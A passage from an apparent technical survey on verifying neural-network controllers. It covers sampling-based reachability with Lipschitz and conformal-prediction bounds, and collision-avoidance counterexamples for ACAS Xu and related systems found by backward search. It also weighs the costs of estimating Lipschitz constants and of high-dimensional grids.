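The price is a Lipschitz constant L for the whole run from starting state to final state. The theorem also assumes that the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the starting set, so samples on the edge are enough. Cover that edge with D balls of radius ε/(2L), and let Λ be the smallest chance that one random sample lands within that radius of a given point on the edge. The chance that all M samples miss some ball is at most

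D·(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

If every ball contains a sample, each point on the edge is within ε/L of a sample. The final state reached from that point is then within ε of a recorded final state, so the padding covers it.

For example, suppose the starting states form a square with sides of 0.5, so the edge is 2 units long in total. With ε = 0.02 and L = 1, the balls have a radius of 0.01, and 100 of them cover the edge. A random point on the edge has a 1% chance of landing in a given ball. With 1,400 samples, the chance of missing at least one ball is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 13,000.

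Lew and colleagues also arrived at 1,400 samples for their neural network test, with the same ε and L and a confidence of at least 99.99%. The plant is linear with two state variables, and the controller has two layers of five neurons. They compared their method, using 1,000 samples, with ReachLP, which computes guaranteed bounds on every layer. ReachLP's sets became looser with each step, and tightening them required splitting the starting set, which took much longer. Their method avoids accumulating error in this way because it samples each run from start to finish. However, they computed the "true" sets in the comparison with the same method, using a million samples and no padding.

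L can grow with the length of the run. If each step moved two nearby states up to 10% further apart, L after nine steps would be about 2.4, and the square would need about 3,500 samples. As with the grid proofs, some limit on the slope is necessary. Lew and colleagues show that without one, some systems need arbitrarily many samples.

### Error limits for a learned model

Ma and colleagues do not limit the slope of the unknown plant. Instead they measure the errors of their learned model, a network that predicts the next state:

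1. From 1,000 new trajectories, they calculate an error margin for every step. A new trajectory should stay within all these margins with a probability of 90%.
2. They take 2,000 further starting states, predict the path from each, and widen it by the margins.
3. They count the starting states whose widened path never touches an unsafe state.

If V of N starting states pass, their theorem gives a probability of safety of at least

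(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

The square root allows for unlucky starting states, α is the error rate of the margins, and δ is the chance that the allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only

(1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83.

The holdout formula would give a tighter limit for the starting states but raise the total only to about 0.85. Most of the loss comes from the error rate of the margins. A smaller α would require wider margins, so fewer paths would pass.

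They calculate the margins in two ways. One divides the 10% error rate equally among the steps. With 1,000 trajectories, this works for at most 100 steps, because beyond that even the largest recorded error is not enough to set a margin. The other gives each trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error. The two methods gave nearly the same results, though the simpler one gave the better guarantee on the drone that moves in a vertical plane.

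Ma and colleagues tested their controllers in seven settings. Four are the cartpole, lane-following and drone problems described earlier. The other three are a drone that must stay half a metre from moving obstacles, a car that reads 72 sensor values, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit.

Their cartpole controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The five rival training methods produced controllers with no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. In the other settings, their controllers' guarantees were better than the rivals' or about as good. On the drones, the closest rivals were the ones that stayed in place. The added safety sometimes reduced performance, and two rival HalfCheetah controllers earned higher rewards but had weaker guarantees.

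The theorem assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Adding the probabilities of the two ways to fail gives a similar bound without that assumption. If 97% of starting states pass and the margins fail in 10% of runs, at least 87% of runs are safe, which is almost the same as the theorem's 0.97 × 0.9 = 87.3%. However, the margins come from a single set of trajectories, so their true failure rate may be somewhat above 10%.

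### Cameras and lidar

Ma and colleagues assume that the controller can measure the state exactly, which a controller that relies on a camera cannot do.

Some of the same researchers addressed this problem earlier in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), using an image generator like the one in the taxiing example. They sample starting states and, for each one, use reachability analysis to check every value of the extra numbers that represent variation in the scene. If V of N starting states pass, the probability of safety is at least V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), with confidence 1 − δ.

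The guarantee is therefore statistical for starting states but covers the worst case for scenes. The method was applied to simulated aircraft landings, simulated lane following and a small physical car. The guarantee relies on the assumption that every image the real camera could take is close to one the generator can produce. Engineers can look for real images that violate this assumption, but a finite collection of images cannot prove it.

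Geng and colleagues question whether generated images are a valid substitute for real ones. They use conformal prediction to bound the perception network's recorded errors and give that bound to a reachability tool, without modeling images.

Perception is often worse in some places than in others. For instance, the racing car's errors are concentrated near the corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and calculate a separate limit for each. This builds on an idea from *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). A search algorithm chooses the regions and divides the total error rate of 5% among them. The table compares their best results with those of an existing method that sets a separate limit for each time step. Size is the total width of the reachable sets over all steps for mountain car, and their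 total area for the racing car.

| | Mountain car, by region | Mountain car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Verification time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |

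The regions clearly help with mountain car, but verification takes five times as long. For the racing car, the gain is about a centimetre. Most of the computing time there comes from the steering rule, which always turns fully left or fully right. Whenever the tool cannot determine which, it has to follow both. Merging similar cases until at most 50 remained reduced the time to 74 hours and the guaranteed distance to 19.92 centimetres. Allowing only 25 reduced the distance to 8.99 centimetres.

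Engineers can avoid statistics if they know the geometry of the scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds an explicit mapping from states to images and computes sound over-approximations of the reachable sets. The proofs hold for images that the mapping covers. Geng and colleagues object that such geometric models miss effects like reflected lidar rays, which would show up in recorded errors.

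### Rare but dangerous states

A system with a small violation probability can still have a state from which it always fails. Suppose a car crashes whenever it starts on a particular bend, and one trip in 2,000 starts there. Its violation probability is 0.05%, which meets a limit of 0.1%, but a driver who lives on that bend has a 100% probability of crashing when setting out from home.

The same is true of error margins. If a learned model is always wrong in 5% of starting states and always right elsewhere, a 90% guarantee holds on average but always fails in those states.

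Setting a separate limit for each region reduces this problem. Geng and colleagues calculate each region's limit from the trajectories that visit it, so large errors near a corner are not averaged with small ones on a straight. Errors within a region are still averaged together. Smaller regions help, but fewer trajectories visit each one, and with too few the calculation gives no finite limit. An engineer could also run a separate holdout test starting from the states that seem most dangerous, but this requires knowing where they are.

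The padded hull of Lew and colleagues avoids averaging over starting states altogether, but only with a Lipschitz constant.

### When operation differs from the samples

The guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the samples. Operating conditions can differ from that distribution because the simulator is inaccurate, the vehicle moves to a new place, or engineers replace the controller. Geng and colleagues test a perception network on blurred images after training it on sharp ones, but the blur is present both in the runs that set the error limits and in the test runs. The experiment shows that the limits can account for a poor network, but not that they still hold when something changes after they are set.

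Huang and colleagues tested such changes on their five-dimensional system. They calibrated sets for 95% coverage, then changed the starting states, the controller or both. Their method splits each state into a prediction and an error. Reachability analysis covers the predictions for every permitted starting state and command, and conformal prediction bounds only the error. The two alternatives calibrate the states directly, one around a model's predictions and the other without a model. The table shows how many test trajectories stayed inside the sets.

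| Change after calibration | Prediction errors calibrated | States calibrated, with a model | States calibrated, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts only at the corners of the permitted set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller instead of random commands | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and constant extreme commands | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

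Every test used permitted starting states and commands. The only difference was that the trajectories more often reached regions that were rare in the calibration data, and the nominal 95% guarantee fell to 11.3%.

Huang and colleagues' method kept its coverage because the error comes mostly from noise, which did not change. Its sets had about six times the volume of the others, making them some 40% wider in each direction. However, the argument for this protection assumes a linear plant. A wrong model also makes the error depend on the controller, so a full guarantee after the controller changes needs an extra margin for the model's error. They did not include this margin in the test and leave estimating it from data to future work. A change in the noise, such as stronger wind, would invalidate the guarantee.

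*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) allows for any change from the simulator's distribution up to a chosen size τ. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the acceptable error rate is 5% and τ is 3%, the engineer calibrates the sets as if the acceptable rate were about 2%. The 5% limit then holds for every distribution within τ of the simulator's.

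The user has to supply τ, the bound on the distance between the simulated and real distributions, and needs evidence from the real system to show that it is large enough. If τ is as large as the acceptable error rate, the method cannot guarantee that rate. Suppose a simulated aircraft meets a severe gust on 0.1% of flights and a real one on 1%. The distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.9%, so no number of simulated flights can guarantee an error rate of 0.5%. To guarantee an error rate of one in a billion, the distance would have to be less than one in a billion.

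## Does success on the grid keep aircraft apart?

A controller can pass every check at the grid points and still be dangerous, because each check concerns one decision and a collision results from a series of them. Julian and Kochenderfer call the ten ACAS Xu properties "only sanity checks" for this reason. Bak and Tran searched for encounters in which the aircraft collide under the early ACAS Xu networks, for which earlier work had proved most of those properties.

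### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran start with the aircraft in collision and work backward to find how they could have got there. If no path leads back to a state in which the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the collision cannot happen. Forward reachability analysis instead starts with the aircraft far apart and follows them until they meet or pass.

Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second. Once a second, a network either lets it drive on or turns it off the road. The network receives the distance to the obstacle rounded to the middle of a 5-metre cell (2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and so on). Any distance from 0 to 8 metres counts as a collision.

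A car in that range was between 10 and 18 metres away one second earlier, and the network kept it driving on. The earlier range touches two cells, so we only need to run the network on 12.5 and 17.5 metres. If the network turns the car aside at 12.5 and keeps it driving on at 17.5, only distances from 15 to 18 metres can lead to a collision. One second before that, the car was between 25 and 28 metres away. If the network turns the car aside at 27.5, no path leads further back, which proves that the car never reaches the collision range.

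For two aircraft the search has five steps:

1. Put the intruder at the origin, flying due east. Divide all the collision states into boxes by the ownship's position and heading and by both speeds. Do this for each previous advisory, and both for aircraft at the same altitude and for aircraft whose altitudes are converging.
2. Calculate where the aircraft in a box were one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
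3. List the rounded states that overlap this earlier set. Run the network on each one, and keep those for which it issues the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. If every rounded state gives that advisory, keep the set whole. Otherwise split it along the rounding boundaries and keep only the parts that match.
5. Repeat from step 2 for everything kept, until nothing is left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

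Step 2 needs no over-approximation. Within one second the ownship turns at a constant rate c, so its position (x, y) and velocity (p, q) satisfy

x′ = p, y′ = q, p′ = −c·q, q′ = c·p.

These equations are linear, so a matrix gives the state one second later and its inverse gives the state one second earlier. Jia and Rinard round the network's inputs, which are a distance and angles. Bak and Tran instead round positions, heading and speeds, then compute the network's inputs from the rounded values. Rounding these quantities gives the cells straight edges, which suit the matrix calculation.

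### What the two theorems guarantee

The method is sound for the rounded system, meaning that it misses no path to a collision. If such a path existed, its last state would lie in one of the boxes. The state before it would lie in the calculated earlier set, in a cell where the network issued the advisory the aircraft followed. The search would therefore keep that cell, and by repeating this step it would follow the path back to its start.

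The completeness theorem covers a procedure that repeats the search with finer rounding. Whenever the search finds a collision of the rounded system, Bak and Tran replay its starting state without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a real collision of the original one. The argument is strongest when a small ball of starting states all receive the same advisories and all collide, because a fine enough box then fits inside the resulting region of collisions. Without such a ball, the procedure ends only because computers store numbers with limited precision, and that could take impractically long.

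The procedure ends with either a collision involving the original controller or a proof that covers only the rounded one, which Teuber and colleagues call "only a surrogate system". The original controller can therefore still be unsafe after a proof.

Like the forward analysis of HCAS, the search checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest speeds, two aircraft flying head-on could pass through the collision circle between checks, so the search could miss some collisions, though the ones it found are real. Bak and Tran point out that enlarging the collision boxes beforehand would cover the moments between checks.

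### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for every speed in the system's range: 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 boxes for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for the altitude case, or

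4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

boxes in all. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding. The sensors were perfect, the intruder flew straight, and the ownship followed every advisory exactly.

In the most worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second comes up behind an ownship flying at 114 feet per second at the same altitude. A calculation from the published starting state shows that the intruder would pass about 4,250 feet to the ownship's right if the ownship held its course. Instead, when the intruder is 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn and repeats it for 47 seconds. These turns, with a few stronger ones at the end, swing the ownship through almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. None of the properties proved for these networks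 covers any state in this encounter.

In another case, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. A steady strong left turn, started when the intruder came into range, would have kept them more than 6,000 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest a longer detection range as a remedy, but the existing range was long enough to avoid this collision.

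Since most of the failures involved a slow ownship, the next attempt was limited to ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million boxes in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe.

The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and finer rounding revealed a real collision at 964.1. In that encounter, the aircraft reach the same altitude after 75 seconds. The networks advise right turns for the last 70 seconds, and the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the collision limit. The advisories caused the collision, since if the ownship had flown straight, the aircraft would have been about 56,000 feet apart when their altitudes met.

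### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulating encounters from starting states drawn uniformly at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each altitude case.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
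| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation found the common failures, in which a slow ownship meets a fast intruder, but missed the extreme ones even in 150 million runs. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly swaps the ownship and intruder speeds.)

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none. For such a batch, the holdout formula would put the collision probability below about 1 in 109,000, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. That bound would be correct even though the aircraft still collide at 964.1 feet per second.

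### Whether the table itself is safe

These collisions could come from the network's errors or from the table it imitates. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, collisions were more common with the table in control than with their large network, which gives some reason to suspect the table. The simulated encounters included sensor noise, though, so the results do not show how many collisions better decisions would have prevented.

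In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a table's decisions directly. They worked with the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Their results concern run 13 of the ACAS Xa table, not the ACAS Xu table, but the same kind of optimisation produces both.

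They began by deriving from the aircraft's motion the situations in which each advisory is safe. Suppose the intruder flies level, and the ownship has a vertical speed of v when it receives an advisory to climb at speed f or more. A pilot who complies accelerates upwards at a rate of at least a. After t seconds the ownship has gained at least

v·t + ½·a·t² before it reaches speed f, and

f·t − (f − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

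The advisory is safe if following it puts the ownship more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever they are within 500 feet horizontally. For example, both aircraft might be in level flight at the same altitude when the ownship is advised to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). With a vertical acceleration a of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the ownship gains 86 feet in 5 seconds and 211 feet in 10. The advisory is safe only if the intruder is at least 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, and a slow reaction by the pilot increases that time.

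Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that an ownship never has a near mid-air collision if all its advisories meet these conditions. They then compared the table's advisory with the conditions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

| Result at the grid point | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| The table's advisory is safe, or no advisory is | 97.7% | 97.6% |
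| The table's advisory is not safe, but another one is | 2.3% (15.2 billion) | 2.4% (15.6 billion) |

The first row combines good decisions with hopeless situations, so it does not show how often the table is safe.

At one of the failing points, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it that is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly. Without any advisory, the ownship would be about 740 feet above the intruder when they came within 500 feet horizontally. But the table's advisory is not to climb, so the ownship levels off and the intruder descends into it. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to improve. At other points, the table gives no advisory although an immediate one would have prevented a collision.

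The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but the real system would often correct its advisory a few seconds later. The analysis also leaves out adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. It is too lenient in other respects, because the intruder never manoeuvres and the comparison covers only grid points, although ACAS Xa interpolates between them.

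### Requirements derived from the aircraft's motion

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of analysis into a requirement on a network. An advisory is "safeable" if the pilot can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by then making the strongest climb or descent available. The network must issue a safeable advisory whenever one exists. If it meets this requirement, it always avoids an intruder that starts in the safeable region.

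Like the control envelope for the braking car, this requirement concerns one decision at a time but implies safety over time.

They tested nine networks for VCAS, the simplified vertical system. Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, so they replaced the curved edges of the unsafe regions with straight lines that enclose slightly more. The resulting 42,032 queries took 11 hours. The networks broke the requirement in 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). In about two thirds of these cases, the network wrongly advised "clear of conflict".

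Many of the other violations occur because the requirement is too strict. In some situations, climbing is safe on one side of a single point and descending is safe on the other. A network meets the requirement there only if it switches between the two advisories at exactly that point, which a trained approximation will almost never do. A lookup table that uses the nearest entry has the same problem, because it can switch only at the borders between cells. The proposed remedy is to apply the requirement only where at least two advisories are safeable, but its effect on the safety guarantee had not yet been worked out.

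Teuber and colleagues checked VCAS networks against the conditions of Jeannin and colleagues, handling the curved edges exactly. They considered intruders in level flight and ignored clear-of-conflict advisories. Of the eight networks they tested, two were safe for unlimited time and six were not. In one failure, the network advises a climb, then reverses to a descent, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. Even the two safe networks failed in some situations with a climbing or descending intruder.

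Julian and Kochenderfer, by contrast, had proved VCAS safe by following whole regions of states forward in time. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different networks and different sets of states. The forward proof covers the states that an encounter can reach while the network is in control. The requirement of Teuber and colleagues covers every state in which a safe advisory still exists, including states that would never arise under a good network.

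### The case for the designers

None of these results shows that a certified collision avoidance system is unsafe. The ACAS Xu networks compress an early prototype, HCAS and VCAS imitate the real systems, and the developers of ACAS Xa used the counterexamples to improve their design. These facts don't remove the doubt about grid checks, because the same early networks had passed most of the checks that people proposed for them.

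The designers also never promised zero collisions. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by developers of ACAS X, the table minimises an expected cost, with a very high cost for a collision and a small one for each advisory, strengthening or reversal. If a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an advisory a cost of 1, the table gives no advisory when one would reduce the probability of a collision by less than 1 in 10,000.

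When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the table may also delay its advisory, because it can be better to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. The intruder's accelerations in the model are random and normally distributed, so no table could reduce the probability of a collision to zero.

The designers' evidence therefore consists of reductions in risk. In simulations, TCAS, the system that ACAS X replaces, reduced the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and followed its advice. Bak and Tran point out that a reduction in total risk can hide a few collisions that the system causes, if it prevents many more.

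If neither a climb nor a descent can prevent a collision, the table gives no advice. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that the ownship can always avoid a manoeuvring intruder if the ownship starts in a safe region and the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit that the ownship can overcome.

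This does not explain the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because their aircraft started more than 60,760 feet apart and the intruder never manoeuvred. In the tail chase and in the encounter at 964.1 feet per second, the ownship would have been safe if it had ignored the advice. It is unclear whether the table's advisories would also have led to these collisions. The backward search could settle this, since it needs only an advisory for each rounded state and so would work on the table too.

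### What each view can still claim

Rounding every measurement to a grid point makes a controller's behaviour in flight easier to analyse, but it does not make the controller safe. Supporters of rounding can use the backward search to claim a safety proof for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, provided that the aircraft uses the rounded controller. The proof covers only the moments when advisories are issued, and it assumes that the intruder flies straight.

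Treating the table as the specification can show only that an exact copy is as safe as the table. Christensen and colleagues guarantee an exact copy at every grid point. Agreement with the table is also a poor measure of safety. The networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe gave the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time for VCAS and 97.9% for HCAS.

Only one of the five approaches, analysing whole regions of states, has proved an unrounded network safe in flight, and those proofs hold only for simplified systems and limited manoeuvres. With requirements like safeability, a verifier can reach the same kind of conclusion by checking single decisions, but someone has to work out the physics first.

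Limiting the network's slope does little to prevent collisions, because its inputs can jump as well as its advisories. In one collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the aircraft have barely moved. The network receives two very different inputs for almost the same situation, so even a small Lipschitz constant would allow its scores to change greatly.

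A measured probability supports the claim that collisions are rare in encounters like the simulated ones, which is the kind of claim the table's designers make. None of the counterexamples in this section contradicts that claim, but it gives no assurance about a particular encounter, such as the tail chase.

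## What it costs to cover the gaps between samples

A proof about the inputs between samples requires knowledge beyond the samples, such as a limit on slope, the plant's equations or a known regularity. Getting this knowledge takes effort, and using it can require more samples than anyone could collect.

### Where a Lipschitz constant comes from

If an engineer uses a Lipschitz constant twice the true one, the grid cells have to be half as wide, so the grid needs 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

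The sound method that needs the least computation multiplies the norms of the network's layers, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. The product can be too high, as it is for the lane-keeping network u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1). When x changes by 1, each neuron's output changes by at most 1, and the output layer could at worst add the two changes, so the product is 1 × 2 = 2. The true constant is 1, because the changes cancel whenever both neurons are active. Such errors multiply from layer to layer, so six layers that each added a factor of 2 would make the estimate 64 times too high.

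Tighter methods analyse all the layers together. LipMIP computes the exact constant for a region of inputs by mixed-integer programming, which tracks whether each ReLU is active. LipSDP computes an upper bound on it by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compares both with sampling on small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The table shows the best of five runs for each method.

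| Hidden layers | LipMIP (exact) | LipSDP (upper bound) | Highest sampled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 8 nodes | 77.09 in 1.5 s | 100.77 (31% too high) | 77.08 (0.01% too low) |
| 2 layers of 8 | 79.25 in 6.2 s | 104.73 (32% too high) | 79.02 (0.3% too low) |
| 2 layers of 20 | 349.67 in 6.0 s | 479.54 (37% too high) | 290.13 (17% too low) |
| 5 layers of 8 | Unfinished after 300 s | 429.07 | 94.15 |

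For the five-layer network, the true constant could be anywhere from 94 to 429, so the upper bound is at most 356% too high. Nazarov and colleagues describe it as at least 356% too high, but they calculate that figure from the sampled slope, which may be lower than the true constant.

In another test, on untrained networks with 64 nodes per layer, LipMIP could handle at most three hidden layers in 60 seconds, LipSDP nine, and sampling with 50,000 points eleven. The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 nodes.

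An engineer can avoid this computation by training the network under a slope limit, as Wei and colleagues do, but the limit makes the network less flexible.

None of these methods covers the plant. Engineers who have its equations can bound its slope by calculus, but the constant also depends on the certificate function, which they may not have found yet. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, handle this by limiting the size of the certificate's coefficients before searching for it. If no certificate fits within the limit, they raise the limit and try again.

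### Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

Without the plant's equations, engineers usually estimate L from data. The steepest slope between sampled inputs, |g(x) − g(y)| / |x − y|, gives only a lower bound. A method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996 uses extreme value theory to estimate how much steeper the slopes could get:

1. Choose a batch of input pairs that lie close together, and calculate the slope between the inputs in each pair.
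2. Keep only the steepest slope in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the steepest slopes, and use its upper end as the estimate of L.

Under this distribution, the probability that a batch's steepest slope is at most y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where a is the upper end, b sets the spread and c the shape.

The choice of distribution rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the rescaled maximum of ever larger batches converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) notes that only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, as the slopes of a Lipschitz function do. However, the maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to another family, so *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) tests whether the reverse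 Weibull fits before using it.

CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), applies the same technique to a network's slopes around a single input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes the technique in a review of current methods. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a version that takes its pairs from existing recordings. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead estimates the whole distribution of slopes, without assuming its shape.

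Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei use the extreme-value method in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, where one example is a network of cooled rooms. Their certificate for a room at temperature x is 0.0153x⁴ − 0.7x² − 0.7, and they estimate its steepest slope between 10°C and 13°C as 116.2564. Differentiating the polynomial gives the same maximum slope, at 13°C.

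Their other constant depends on the rooms' unknown dynamics, so the estimate of 55.5 can't be checked against a formula. The proof would still hold if the true value were 54 times higher, so an error large enough to break it is unlikely. But they assume in a footnote that their estimates are accurate, and the theorem they rely on guarantees this only as the number of samples goes to infinity and the distance between paired inputs goes to zero.

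### How an estimate can miss the steepest slope

Suppose the requirement is g(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and

g(x) = x²/2 − 1

everywhere except between 0.400 and 0.402. There, a fault like the one in the braking network adds a narrow spike of height 1. Outside the spike the slope equals x and never exceeds 1. Inside the spike it reaches about 1,000, and at x = 0.401 the value of g is 0.08, which violates the requirement.

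An engineer who samples slopes at 100 random points, in ten batches of ten, has an 82% chance of missing the spike, because each point misses it with probability 0.998 and 0.998¹⁰⁰ is about 0.82. If they all miss, the largest slope in each batch is just below 1, and the distribution fitted to those maxima ends near 1. With L = 1, a grid of ten cells passes easily, because the highest value at a cell's centre is −0.55 and g could rise by at most 0.05 from there to the cell's edge. No centre falls in the spike, so the engineer accepts a false requirement as proven.

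By the holdout formula, the 100 slopes show with 95% confidence that the slope of g exceeds 1 on at most 3% of the interval. The data don't limit how steep g is in that 3%. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states the general rule that, unless every input has been sampled, data can provide a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant but not an upper one.

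Testing the fit does not help find a spike that the samples missed. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the data with the fitted curve, and calculates a standard error. In the example, the slopes outside the spike follow the fitted distribution, so the test would very likely pass. The standard error measures how much the batches differ from one another, so it cannot account for a region that none of them reached.

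Taking more samples helps, and 10,000 would almost certainly hit this spike. But in six dimensions, a steep region that spans a tenth of each axis fills only a millionth of the space, so it takes about 3 million random samples to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

Nazarov and colleagues try to find steep regions sooner by choosing where to sample. Their algorithm scores each region by the steepest slope found so far, plus a bonus that is larger if the region has few samples or its slopes vary a lot. It samples the region with the highest score and occasionally splits a region in half. The estimate never exceeds the true constant and converges to it as the number of samples goes to infinity. They do not establish how fast it converges, so the error after any finite number of samples has no known limit. On the network with two layers of 20 nodes, 150,000 samples gave an estimate 17% too low,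 compared with 21% for uniform sampling.

An error of that size can matter. Salamati and colleagues check whether three rooms starting between 17°C and 18°C stay below 29°C for 15 minutes. They sample 6 million states and simulate 400 random disturbances from each, which takes about five minutes of computing. They conclude with 99% confidence that the rooms stay safe with a probability of at least 80%.

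The paper's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, and its condition holds only if the constant is at most about 1.75. The constant must also cover the requirement that the barrier function is never negative. Yet the published function rises from about 0 with every room at 17°C to about 51 with every room at 30°C. The straight-line distance between these states is 22.5 degrees, so the average slope between them is already more than 2.

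The estimate is therefore too low for the theorem. The conclusion probably still holds, because anyone can check that requirement from the function's formula. The equations behind the simulation give a slope below 1.5 for the condition that involves how the rooms change over time.

### Growth with the number of dimensions

A grid with 40 values per axis has 40ⁿ points in n dimensions. The table shows how long evaluating them all would take at one microsecond each, roughly the time Jia and Rinard's large network took per evaluation.

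| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.002 s |
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 68 minutes |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 76 days |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 530,000 years |

The number of samples grows even faster if L refers to straight-line distance, because the corners of a cell get further from its centre as dimensions are added. A six-dimensional grid would need 27 times as many samples, or about 110 billion, to keep every input as close to a sample as in the two-dimensional grid.

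Grids for real controllers stay manageable because they use fewer values per axis. Jia and Rinard's grid covers five inputs with 860,672 points because it has only four values for each aircraft's speed. The ACAS Xu table covers six inputs with nearly 90 million points for each previous advisory, an average of about 21 values per axis. These grids can stay this small because nobody has to prove anything about the space between the points, either because the system rounds its inputs or because the check covers only the table entries.

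Checks that cover the space between samples take more computing time per cell. The HCAS proof by Julian and Kochenderfer took about 11 milliseconds of processor time per cell, and the check by Clavière and colleagues took about 5 seconds per starting cell on a 24-core machine.

Covering the gaps takes the most work when the plant is unknown, because each sample then requires running the system. The three-room study used 2.4 billion simulated transitions. Collecting that many one after another in a real building, at five minutes each, would take about 23,000 years. The study's formula gives nearly 5 trillion sampled states for six rooms, about 800,000 times as many as for three.

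### Ways to use fewer samples

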